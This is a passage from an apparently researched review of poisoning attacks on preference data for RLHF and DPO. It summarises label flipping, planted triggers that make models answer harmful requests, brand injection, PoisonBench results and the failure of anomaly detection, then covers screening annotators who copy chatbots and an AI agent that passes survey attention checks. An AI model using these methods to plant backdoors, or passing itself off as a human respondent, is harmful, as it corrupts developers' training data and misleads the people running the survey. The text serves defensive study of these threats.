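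They begin with a reward model whose internal representation stays fixed, so that training adjusts only its last layer. The model describes each response by $n$ numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. In this case, the labels influence the trained model only through $n$ totals, one for each feature:

$$T_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i\, d_{ik}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\theta_i$ is the probability that the label in comparison $i$ favours the first response, and $d_{ik}$ is the first response's value on feature $k$ minus the second's. Any two sets of labels with the same $n$ totals produce the same reward function.

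Suppose a reward model's only feature is length, and an attacker plans to reverse ten labels, each with a preferred response 10 words shorter than the rejected one. Reversing a single label with a preferred response 100 words shorter changes the total length difference by the same amount, so it produces the same reward model. Matching the totals is harder with thousands of features, but Kusaka and colleagues show that a standard optimisation program can find the smallest set of reversals that does so.

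The saving depends on the dataset having many more comparisons than the model has features. In simulations it appeared when there were about five times as many. The paper also proves that if a second representation contains everything in the first and more, an attack on it requires reversing at least as many labels. Richer features therefore protect the developer, as long as training leaves them fixed.

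The theory makes three other assumptions that favour the attacker: the attacker knows the whole labelled dataset, can set fractional probabilities instead of simply reversing labels, and faces a developer who fits the reward model perfectly. To test how well the idea works without these assumptions, the researchers took the 5% of labels that RankPoison had chosen, used their method to shorten the list, and trained three full language models with DPO. The percentages in the last two columns show how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

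| Dataset and model | Fewer labels reversed | Extra length, RankPoison | Extra length, shortened list |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20% | 163% | 127% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 74,000 comparisons, the attacker needed roughly a tenth fewer flips for about the same effect. The larger reductions on HH-RLHF came with a weaker attack. For Phi-3.5-mini, the attacker reversed 30% fewer labels but produced only half as much extra length. The Llama results on HH-RLHF also varied considerably between runs. A fairer test would compare the shortened list with a RankPoison attack restricted to the same number of flips. On a third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons,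 the method did not reduce the number of flips because the models had more features than there were training comparisons.

In practice, choosing labels more carefully has so far only slightly reduced the number an attacker needs to reverse. But the theory suggests that a developer deciding how many labels to accept from people they don't trust can't safely rely on the number reversed in published attacks, because a better-chosen set might have the same effect with fewer.

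### Why each flip has a predictable effect on DPO

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (ICML 2026) determines whether an attacker can calculate in advance what a set of flips will do in a simplified form of DPO. This form assumes a log-linear model, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features.

In the first section's rice example, a true label pushed the score gap one way with strength 0.31 and a false label pushed it the other way with strength 0.69, so replacing one with the other changes the push by 1. If the model had been surer of the right answer, the two strengths might have been 0.05 and 0.95, but they would still add up to 1. In log-linear DPO, reversing a label therefore shifts the gradient, the vector that tells training which way to move, by a fixed amount:

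$$\tilde{g}_i - g_i = \beta\,(\psi_i^{w} - \psi_i^{l})$$

Here $g_i$ and $\tilde{g}_i$ are the contributions of comparison $i$ before and after the reversal, $\psi_i^{w}$ and $\psi_i^{l}$ are the features of the originally winning and losing responses, and $\beta$ is DPO's setting for how closely the model must stay to its starting point. The right-hand side does not depend on how far training has progressed.

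An attacker who wants to bring the model to a particular set of parameters can therefore calculate the total shift needed and look for label flips whose individual shifts, added as vectors, equal it. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and for some targets no combination of flips works. But the paper gives two search methods that succeed under stated conditions.

An exact attack needs at least $\lVert g^{\dagger} \rVert / (2\beta)$ flips, where $g^{\dagger}$ is the gradient of the clean dataset's loss at the attacker's target. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 20, the minimum is 100 flips. Another result rules out every attack of a given size when the shifts caused by individual flips are short and point in varied directions. Developers could in principle compute these guarantees from the dataset, but only for a specific target, and they don't know in advance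 which target an attacker will choose.

The experiments were very small. Using records from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the researchers tested one search method on 50 comparisons with seven flips and the other on up to 401 comparisons with ten. They chose the flips first and used the result as the target, so they knew that a solution existed. The tests show that the search can recover a hidden set of flips, but not how often an attacker could reach a target of their own choosing. This is especially uncertain for a full-size neural network, whose features change during training. The shift from each flip then generally depends on the model's current state, so the attacker can no longer add up fixed shifts.

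### Moving a whole policy takes data in proportion

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a model adopt a target policy, meaning a complete rule for choosing responses. This attacker is stronger than an annotator who only labels, because it adds comparisons instead of reversing existing ones. It also knows the training method and the existing data, and can always find a pair of responses that differ in exactly the desired way.

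In the simplest form of RLHF, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the number of additions an attacker needs depends on the number of situations and actions, how precisely the attacker wants to hit the target, and the size and spread of the existing data. With the penalty, it depends on the distance between the target and the starting model instead of the number of situations and actions. DPO behaves similarly, but the analysis suggests it tends to stay closer to the starting model than RLHF does when the target is far away.

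The ICML paper summarizes this analysis as showing that the poison must grow in proportion to the original dataset. In the MIT experiment on thumbs ratings, however, the number of poisoned records seemed to matter more than their share. The two results can be reconciled because the amount of poison needed depends on how much of the clean data bears on the target. If the dataset in the medicine example doubled in size with the same mix of topics, the attacker would have to reverse 800 labels instead of 400. If all the new comparisons were about poetry, 400 would still be enough. Almost none of the clean data contradicts an invented fact, whereas all of it counts against an attempt to change the whole policy.

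Adding comparisons is also less efficient than reversing labels, because a reversal removes an honest label as well as supplying a false one. An attacker would have to add 1,000 comparisons to bring the cautious share down to 40%, but could achieve the same by reversing 400.

### Small models and full knowledge

The largest language model in any of these experiments has 13 billion parameters, and most have 7 billion or fewer. It isn't clear whether a larger model would be easier or harder to attack. In the AAAI theory, richer fixed features make an attack harder, and random flips have also done less damage to larger reward models. But on the Amazon data, Wu and colleagues needed to flip 10% of the labels for complete success against a linear model and only 5% against a more flexible neural network.

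The assumption that the attacker knows the full dataset limits the conclusions more. An annotator best fits the label-only restriction but sees only the comparisons on their own screen. People who see the whole dataset, such as a platform operator or dataset publisher, can usually change the text too. An insider at a labelling firm who can edit votes but not responses would fit both assumptions, and so might someone who has bribed annotators and told them what to look for.

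Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew, and could alter, only part of the data. Success fell fairly slowly as that part shrank, which is bad for developers. But they tested this only on the simulated robots and video games, where a handful of flips may teach the model something general about which movements are good. On the medicine question, an annotator with 6% of the labels competes directly with the other 94%. None of these studies gave an annotator a random 5% of the comparisons for a language model and measured what that person could achieve.

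## What can an attacker achieve by inserting whole comparisons?

An attacker who writes the text of comparisons as well as the labels can make a model ignore its safety rules whenever a chosen phrase appears, or mention a brand in nearly all of its answers. In published experiments, this has mostly required poisoning between 0.5% and 5% of the preference dataset. This attacker often doesn't need to see the rest of the data, whereas one who reverses existing labels usually does. Researchers don't yet know whether a larger dataset gives any protection, because the attack's success may depend on either the share of poisoned records or their number.

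### Why a trigger needs no majority

In the medicine example, the attacker had to reverse more than 300 labels because most of the 1,000 comparisons on that subject favoured the cautious answer. With a trigger, the attacker doesn't have to outweigh those comparisons. The attacker picks a phrase that honest contributors almost never write, adds it to some prompts, and marks the reckless answer as preferred in each. Nearly all comparisons containing the phrase then favour the reckless answer. A model that has learned from honest comparisons to prefer caution everywhere will at first prefer it here too. But because the phrase distinguishes the poisoned comparisons from the honest ones, the model can fit both by preferring the reckless answer only when the phrase appears.

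The switch is also hard to notice because prompts without the phrase get much the same answers as before, and the developer's held-back comparisons don't contain the phrase.

An attacker who writes the responses can also put a brand or a claim into a good answer and mark that answer as preferred over a worse one. This works even without a trigger. The label is correct because the preferred answer is better, so a reviewer would have nothing to object to except the mention of the brand or claim.

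### Planting a trigger through human feedback

Rando and Tramèr's 2023 attack is an early example of the trigger design, though their attacker doesn't write the responses. To simulate the attack, they added a trigger to the prompts in a random subset of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF and swapped the labels in that subset. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

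Rando and Tramèr found the reward model easy to poison. Without poisoned data, their smaller reward model scored the safer response higher in 73% of test comparisons. When they poisoned 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons), this fell to 42.5% on prompts containing the trigger, below the 50% expected from guessing. With 5% poisoned, it fell to 28%. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74% even with 10% of the data poisoned. Seven different triggers showed similar trends, including one that was a single token long.

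Getting the behaviour into the finished language model took about ten times as many poisoned comparisons. The researchers trained models against the poisoned reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method) and tested them on 224 prompts with and without the trigger. The trigger produced harmful answers only when at least 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, were poisoned. A rate of 3% was enough if the reinforcement learning ran for two passes over the data instead of one, although the effect was weaker. It was also enough if the attacker targeted a single harmful subject, but then the trigger did little on other subjects.

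Reinforcement learning probably resists the attack because the model learns only from its own responses, which the attacker can't label. If the model rarely writes harmful answers, the poisoned reward model has few chances to reward them. When the attack did succeed, however, reinforcement learning made it more dangerous, because the trigger also worked on kinds of harmful requests that weren't in the poisoned data. This did not happen when the researchers only fine-tuned a model on the same preferred responses.

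Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% of the data is probably impractical. That may be too optimistic for a dataset like HH-RLHF, whose busiest workers each supplied about 4%, but the attack also depends on nobody checking the labels.

### Working a brand into the answers

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably without a trigger. They had a Google language model write replies similar to ones that people had preferred, but with the mention added. Most of the inserted comparisons marked one of these replies as better than a reply that people had rejected. The rest taught the reward model to dislike mentions in the wrong tone.

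They added 3,500 comparisons to the roughly 349,000 in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit votes, for a poisoning rate of 1%. They added 2,000 to the 44,000 in a helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF, for a rate of 4.6%. They also put the poisoned replies into the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before preference training.

On HH-RLHF, reward models trained on the poisoned data scored the poisoned reply above the reply people had liked best 88% of the time on average, compared with 22% for a reward model trained on clean data. On the Reddit data, the rate rose from 65% to 90%. Accuracy on honest comparisons did not change on either dataset.

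Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter language model by having it write 32 responses to each prompt, fine-tuning it on the response that the reward model scored highest, and repeating this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers. Of the 24 attempts, 18 succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the 12 attempts to plant praise, the model mentioned the target in at least 95% of its answers.

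That rate would make it hard for an attacker to stay hidden. A chatbot that praises a soft drink in almost every reply, relevant or not, would attract complaints within hours. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker might limit the mentions to certain prompts, but they didn't test that approach.

Their results also fit the idea that reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already writes. The attack succeeded every time the fine-tuned model mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its samples. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's responses, few of the chosen responses mentioned the target until most of the available ones did. They conclude that a developer should get the data for fine-tuning and for the reward model from different sources, so that one bad supplier can't affect both. However, they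 only simulated the clean model's choices and did not train a language model on them.

### PoisonBench: 22 models and eight scenarios

These early studies each covered one or two model families. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used a trigger and wrote or rearranged the responses, but left the fine-tuning data clean and trained with DPO.

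PoisonBench has two kinds of attack with four scenarios each. Content injection poisons 3% of HH-RLHF to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the trigger appears. Alignment deterioration poisons 5% of UltraFeedback to make answers to triggered prompts less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions. It chooses pairs whose responses are about equally good overall but differ in the target quality, so that swapping their labels doesn't look odd.

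The effect of content injection varied widely by model and by target. It raised the target's frequency by 82 percentage points on average in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Mistral named Tesla in about 4% of triggered answers and Starbucks in 86%. Without the trigger, most models stayed within two points of their clean versions.

Larger models were not consistently safer. The table shows the average rise in mentions and the average fall in the targeted quality. The clean models scored between about 40 and 75 on the quality scale.

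| Model family | Sizes (billion parameters) | Rise in mentions (points) | Fall in quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 / 7 / 14 / 32 | 8 / 31 / 78 / 54 | 16 / 28 / 31 / 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 / 14 | 37 / 82 | 24 / 29 |
| OLMo | 1 / 7 | 10 / 15 | 13 / 17 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 / 9 | 11 / 9 | 20 / 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 / 9 | 2 / 1 | 24 / 27 |
| Llama-2 | 7 / 13 | 67 / 12 | 20 / 24 |

Fu and colleagues call the effect of model size mixed, which is accurate for the mentions. Quality fell more in the bigger model of every family, partly because bigger models start with better scores. Qwen-2.5 lost nearly the same proportion of its helpfulness score at 0.5 billion parameters (78%) as at 14 billion (82%).

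They also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% on three models and found that it had a log-linear effect:

$$\ln f = a\,r + b$$

Here $f$ is the share of triggered answers that name the target, $r$ is the poisoning rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and target. For Llama-3-8B with Tesla as the target, $a$ is about 143 and $b$ about −7.4, so each additional percentage point of poison multiplies $f$ by about 4.2. For the other models and for Trump as the target, the multiplier ranged from 1.8 to 6.2.

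The formula from Fu and colleagues predicts that Llama-3-8B will name Tesla in 0.25% of its answers at a poisoning rate of 1%, 4.5% at a rate of 3%, and 79% at a rate of 5%. Most of the predicted increase comes between 3% and 5%, which suggests that a small amount of poison has little effect, although Fu and colleagues conclude that it can change a model dramatically. The formula is only a rough guide. For Qwen-1.5-14B at a rate of 3%, it predicts about 6%, but the main experiment found 65%.

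The attack's effect depended heavily on the trigger. With the ordinary phrase used in the main tests, the attack raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by under 6 points, but across eight triggers the rise ranged from 5 to 97 points. The main tests may therefore understate how vulnerable some models are. Phrases that fitted badly with the surrounding text tended to work best, but they are also easier for a careful reader of the data to spot.

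A model can also respond to triggers that the attacker never planted. In one test, every prompt stated the current year, which was 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 in the clean ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year up to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It stayed near 30 for 2026 and 2027, which had not appeared in training. Rewording a trigger phrase weakened the effect but did not always remove it, so blocking the exact wording of one trigger might not solve the problem.

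### Choosing which comparisons to poison

Rando and Tramèr chose the records to poison at random in their main tests. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested whether an attacker who chose them carefully would need fewer. They used the same 42,500 comparisons and again added a trigger and swapped the labels, but they trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO rather than with a reward model.

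In their best method, the attacker trains a model on the clean data, then poisons the comparisons in which that model most strongly favours the honest winner, because a false label has the most effect there. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful a Llama 2 model's answers to triggered prompts were after five training passes over the data.

| Comparisons poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen by score |
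|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212, chosen by score, did as much harm as poisoning 4% at random. The attack did less well on a second measure, based on a reward model trained on clean data, where it scored 2.5, against 3.0 for a random 4% and 4.3 for a random 5%. Choosing by score still greatly reduced the number of poisoned comparisons needed, since random poisoning at 0.5% had almost no effect on either measure.

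Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection against PPO and found that it barely helped. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training a reward model first and then a language model weakens a well-chosen attack, whereas DPO passes the attacker's choices straight into the model. That would make DPO the riskier method, at least for triggers. DPO also trains the model directly on the attacker's text, without the model first having to generate something similar.

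Selecting comparisons this way requires the clean dataset and a model trained on it, which most attackers don't have. The best comparisons for attacking one model are also often not the best for another. The top 0.5% for Mistral and for Gemma overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2's list barely overlapped with either. Attacks without a trigger were far less efficient. To make a model generally harmful by swapping labels alone, an attacker had to swap about 25% of them, chosen by score, which had as much effect as swapping 50% at random.

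### Why anomaly detection missed the poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues then looked for the poisoned comparisons with methods developed mainly for image classifiers. These methods rely on poisoned records looking unusual. The team checked how the model represented each record internally, how each record changed the model during training, and how badly the model fitted it.

The model's internal representations did not separate poisoned records from clean ones, even when 5% of the data was poisoned. When the researchers grouped the records by their effect on training, the groups made up mostly of poison contained only one to five records each. Removing the 10% of comparisons that the model fitted worst also missed most of the poison, probably because a trigger is a very regular pattern that a model learns quickly.

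Removing the comparisons that the model fitted *best* worked somewhat better. It caught about 60% of the poison that the attacker had chosen by score when 5% of a Mistral model's data was poisoned. It missed most of the randomly chosen poison, so an attacker who expected this check could choose at random instead, though they would need more records.

Fu and colleagues had more success with a blunter filter, which discards all but the 10% of comparisons that score highest for following instructions. On Llama-3-8B it cut the loss of helpfulness from 48 points to 8. But it was tested only on an attack whose preferred responses were deliberately bad, and it might do little against a good answer that also mentions a brand. The researchers also removed planted behaviour after training, with methods that require the developer to know the trigger or have the poisoned records.

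### Poisoning more than one training stage

Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the comparisons, and Rando and Tramèr did the same for simplicity. Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuning was the more vulnerable stage. In the small model Phi-2, content injection raised mentions by 86 points through the fine-tuning data and by under 4 points through the comparisons.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tests poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned comparisons, separately and together, on Llama-3-8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse made it answer more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Later preference training on clean comparisons, with either DPO or PPO, brought that figure back to almost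 zero.

The behaviour was dormant, though, and some poison in the preference data could bring it back. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with DPO. The record counts are calculated from the reported percentages, assuming the DPO stage used all of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons.

| Fine-tuning examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Records in total | Harmful answers to triggered prompts |
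|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of refusals (180) | none | 180 | 0% |
| none | 1.5% (638) | 638 | 93% |
| 0.5% of refusals (23) | 1% (425) | 448 | 100% |
| 2% of refusals (90) | 0.5% (213) | 303 | 61% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare the second and third rows as two ways to use the same 1.5% poisoning budget. The split attack actually needs about 190 fewer records, because its fine-tuning percentage covers only the refusals. But it raises the success rate by only seven points, since poisoning the comparisons alone already achieves most of the effect.

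With PPO, neither attack worked alone. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect when the fine-tuning data was clean. Combining the attacks succeeded on the larger models but failed on the smallest. Rando and Tramèr, however, report in a footnote that their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. The two studies used different models, and the 2026 paper is inconsistent about which of its models produced the result for poisoned comparisons alone, so neither study settles the question.

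The paper's strong results come from using one trigger in both stages, which requires one attacker or two who cooperate, so its warning about separate attackers who each look harmless needs some qualification. When Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage its own trigger, the later trigger dominated under DPO and both had very little effect under PPO. A clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO removed most of the fine-tuning poison, and later poisoned comparisons could not restore it.

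They note that one kind of training can't be attacked through preference data. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization) as they describe it, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program checks each against a rule, such as whether a sum is right, and training favours the answers that pass. Nobody labels comparisons, so an attacker has no labels to poison. This works for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and some programming. A program can't check whether an answer is tactful or whether a refusal was justified, so developers still need human judgments or a substitute for those. GRPO also doesn't protect the data used in earlier fine-tuning.

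### Is it the share or the number that matters?

Rando and Tramèr's 212 comparisons were 0.5% of their dataset. In a dataset ten times as large, an attacker would have to plant about 2,100 comparisons if the attack needs a fixed share of the data, but still only 212, or 0.05%, if it needs a fixed number. Collecting more honest data would therefore be a defence only if the attack needs a fixed share.

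The best evidence that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples comes mostly from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They found that planting a hidden behaviour took nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every size. The largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poisoned documents needed fell by about the same factor. They report the same pattern for fine-tuning.

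The effect in PoisonBench rises steeply with the poisoning rate, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the share of poisoned comparisons from the effect of their number. Fu and colleagues kept the dataset at about 160,000 comparisons, so the two rose together, from 16 poisoned comparisons at a rate of 0.01% to about 8,000 at 5%. Their result for Llama-3-8B could equally be that each additional 1,600 poisoned comparisons multiplies mentions of Tesla by 4.2.

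Rando and Tramèr state that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen in training. Their evidence is that a 3% attack over two passes through the data was weaker than a 5% attack over one, although training used poisoned prompts about 2,550 times in the first case and 2,130 in the second. This shows that repeating poisoned records is less effective than adding distinct ones, but it doesn't show that the rate itself matters, because the 3% attack had both a lower rate and fewer distinct records.

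The experiments differ in other ways that could affect the answer. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more text, and a larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, which would hide some of the dilution. In pre-training, the model also learns directly from the attacker's words. In RLHF, the attack has to pass through a reward model and then through the language model's own responses, and clean training at either step can weaken it.

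There are some hints in preference data that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned comparisons rather than a fixed share. Baumgärtner and colleagues got similar results from reward models trained with 3,500 poisoned comparisons (1% of the data) and with 2,000 (4.6%). But the datasets were different, and the clean reward model for the Reddit data already tended to score the poisoned replies higher. The MIT test on thumbs ratings also suggests a fixed number for invented news.

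If dilution works as it does for reversed labels, where only honest data on the same subject weakens the attack, adding honest comparisons should barely weaken a trigger. Only the attacker uses the trigger phrase, so honest comparisons contain almost no information about it. A trigger that unlocks harmful answers may be an exception, because thousands of honest comparisons teach the model to refuse the same requests without the phrase. None of these studies added clean comparisons while keeping the poisoned ones fixed, so a developer who relies on a large dataset to weaken a trigger is relying on an untested defense.

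## Can screening tell which annotators are honest?

Screening catches many of the annotators who click without reading, but it is much worse at finding those who submit a chatbot's answers. Ordinary checks look for mistakes that inattentive people make but chatbots rarely do. Newer methods compare an annotator's labels with a language model's. In simulations, these methods usually rank annotators who copy a chatbot as more suspicious than honest ones, but in a workforce with few copiers, most of the people they flag would be honest.

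### Test questions and trap questions

A developer can mix comparisons with known answers into an annotator's work. Suppose there are ten, each pairing a sensible response with a plainly bad one, and the developer drops anyone who gets fewer than eight right. Someone clicking at random passes about 5% of the time. An honest annotator who picks the sensible response 95% of the time passes about 99% of the time.

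Test questions with known answers do little to catch a worker who uses a chatbot. Developers pay for comparisons because they don't know which response people prefer, so they can only test workers on the exceptions where the better response is obvious. A chatbot gets those right too, so passing shows only that the worker or a chatbot read the responses.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center test of how well such checks work, based on 11,114 American adults who took an online survey in November 2024. The survey included four trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station or used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had invented. About 18% of respondents said yes to at least one.

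Removing those people almost eliminated the habit of saying yes to everything, cutting the share who answered yes to ten or more of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. Nonsensical or irrelevant written answers fell less, from 12% to 7%. A commercial prescreening service flagged nearly half of the same respondents and improved the data by about as much, so it may have removed many more honest people. Pew couldn't count those honest people, because it had no independent record of who was honest.

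Mercer also cites research in which checks for speed and for repeatedly choosing the same option missed most bogus respondents. The second check should work better on comparisons if the developer shuffles which response appears first, because an annotator who doesn't choose by position would then pick the first response 16 times in a row only about once in 65,000 attempts. But neither check is much use against annotators who copy a chatbot's verdicts, because those verdicts vary with the responses, and Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users did not finish sooner than other people.

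Checking identities would have made Pew's data worse. The researchers asked respondents for a name and address and looked for a match in a national voter file. Keeping only those who matched would have removed 64% of the sample and raised the share who said yes to nearly everything to 12%. Respondents who refused to give their details were more careful, and only 3% of them answered this way, compared with 12% of those who gave them. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, though perhaps not their own. A labelling firm that demands documents could lose careful annotators in the same way.

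### Making a chatbot harder to use

A developer can also try to prevent copying. In their July 2023 trial on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned the 720 workers, who were summarising medical abstracts, to nine groups of about 80. The groups differed in what the instructions said about language models and in whether the page made them awkward to use. The table shows the share of workers who used a language model, as estimated by the researchers' classifier.

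| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct instruction with either obstacle reduced use to about 16% of workers. The estimate for each group is uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction, so small differences between groups mean little. Across the whole trial, asking workers to use their own words had no statistically detectable effect.

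The researchers also measured quality by how many of the abstract's key terms each summary kept. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those by workers who had received the direct instruction kept fewer, and the researchers don't know why. Summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept more key terms than the human ones but were much more similar to one another.

Preventing workers from pasting text can also hide evidence of chatbot use. In the group that was told directly not to use a chatbot and could not paste, the strict check for signs of a chatbot flagged nobody, but 9.1% admitted using one and the classifier estimated 15.8%. The strict check looked partly for stray text from ChatGPT's web page, which these workers could not paste in. A developer who relied on that check would have concluded that the two measures had stopped chatbot use.

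Disabling paste is a weaker obstacle for comparisons, because the annotator only has to click. A developer could block copying of the responses, but a worker could still photograph the screen. Veselovsky's team noted in 2023 that chatbots had already begun to interpret images, which also makes it less effective to show the text as a picture.

### Can software pass the checks by itself?

The workers in that trial had to copy text between two windows, but Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether a program could complete surveys with no person involved. His program, built on OpenAI's o4-mini model, took 20 standard attention checks 300 times each and failed ten of the 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed an impossible experience, such as a trip to the moon, so trap questions like Pew's would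 probably have missed it. When Westwood set tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, the program declined almost every time.

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed attention checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding, so it is unsurprising that the checks failed against a capable model. But Westwood built his own program, and his results don't show how many such programs are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others overstated the danger and confused several distinct risks. The journal that had published his study rejected their reply. One member of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, so they have an interest in the answer, though their argument may still be right.

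Better tests exist. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that few people and many agents failed. The best of these measured typing, for example by checking for an unnaturally even rhythm. Others asked questions that few people could answer, or included instructions in transparent text that software reads and people can't see.

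Together, the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people who took the survey in person and every commercial agent working from simple instructions. Across the seven online platforms, they flagged from 6% of respondents on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. The Prolific figure was not statistically different from the in-person figure. An agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1 and took almost three times as long as a person. The researchers recommend changing the tests often so that nobody can prepare for them.

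Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's own checker identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The test's lead author works for Prolific. With 124 people, the checker could plausibly have produced no false alarms even if its true false-alarm rate were as high as about 2.4%.

Most of these methods are of limited help with preference labels. Clicking on a response leaves no typing to measure, and according to its paper, the seven-platform test may miss people who use AI to help with their answers but don't hand over the whole survey. Hidden instructions might still expose an annotator who copies the page's text into a chatbot, but they would not show up in a photograph of the screen.

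### Scoring annotators by agreement

A developer can also examine the labels themselves, most simply by checking how often an annotator agrees with others who labelled the same comparisons. This requires paying for at least two labels per comparison, but many preference datasets have only one.

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, uses the same overlapping labels to estimate each annotator's error rates without any known answers. It works in a loop:

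1. Guess the right answer to every question, for instance by majority vote.
2. For each annotator, count how often they gave each label when the guessed answer was A and when it was B. These counts give the annotator's error rates.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first picks A and the other two pick B. The first annotator's choice gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and the other two choices together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for B. A is therefore four times as likely as B to be right, even though the majority chose B.

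The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but people who copy the same chatbot don't. If three of the five annotators on every comparison copy one chatbot, its answer always wins the vote. The first round therefore estimates that the copiers make no errors and rates the two honest annotators by how often they agree with the chatbot. Each further round gives the copiers' labels at least as much weight, so the method ends up treating the chatbot's answers as correct and the honest annotators as unreliable.

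Simple agreement scores can fail well before copiers form a majority. Suppose two honest annotators agree with each other on 70% of comparisons, an honest annotator agrees with the chatbot on 60%, and all copiers submit the same chatbot labels. If 10% of annotators copy, an honest annotator agrees with a random colleague 69% of the time, and a copier does so 64% of the time. The two rates are equal when 20% copy. When 30% copy, the copier's rate is higher, at 72% against 67%, so any bonus for agreement would reward copying.

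Dawid–Skene also assumes that each question has a right answer. Where people simply want different things, the method counts the minority's taste as error.

### Allowing for the chatbot's own answer

Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested the survey platforms, proposed a way round the copying problem in 2025. The requester, meaning whoever is paying for the labels, asks a language model to label the comparisons too, and gives annotators credit only for agreement that the model's answer can't explain. For a choice between two responses, the method works like this:

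1. Ask a language model which response is better in each comparison.
2. Sort the comparisons into two piles, one where the model chose A and one where it chose B.
3. Within a pile, measure how often an annotator's label matches another annotator's label on the same comparison.
4. Measure how often the annotator's label on one comparison matches the other annotator's label on a different comparison in the same pile. This is the agreement to expect by chance.
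5. Subtract the second rate from the first, and average over the two piles according to their size.

In symbols, annotator $i$'s score against another annotator $j$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{k} P(Z=k)\,\big[\Pr(x_{i,q}=x_{j,q} \mid Z=k) - \Pr(x_{i,q}=x_{j,q'} \mid Z=k)\big]$$

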